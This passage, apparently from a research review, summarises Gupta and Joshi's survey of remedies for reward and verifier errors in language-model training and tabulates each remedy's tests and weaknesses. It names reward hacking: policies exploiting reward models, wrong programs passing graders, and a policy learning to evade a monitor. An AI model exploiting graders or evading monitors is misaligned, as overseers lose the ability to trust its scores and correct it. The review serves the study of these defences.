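Gupta and Joshi find no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies they reviewed test a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

| Remedy | Tested against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Errors of reward models | Limits distance, not direction |
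| Early stopping | No controlled test here; inferred from training curves | Needs a second measure; no help if quality falls from the start |
| Capped reward | No controlled test here; inferred from the formula | Depends on the level chosen |
| Step-scoring model used only when the checker gives no signal | Exploitation of that model | Leaves the checker's errors in place |
| Reward model retrained on current outputs | An outdated reward model | Costly; a second retraining gave mixed results |
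| Repaired tests or graders | Wrong programs that pass; grader exploits | Repairs can reject correct answers |
| Second checker for rejected answers | Correct answers that rules reject | Adds false positives |
| Correction for known error rates | Random errors; rejections caused by format | Fails when wrong labels follow the model's own mistakes |
| Audits | Planted or known exploitable errors | Need a reliable second check |
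| Penalties or filtering on flagged rollouts | One loophole in a programming task | The policy may learn to evade the monitor |
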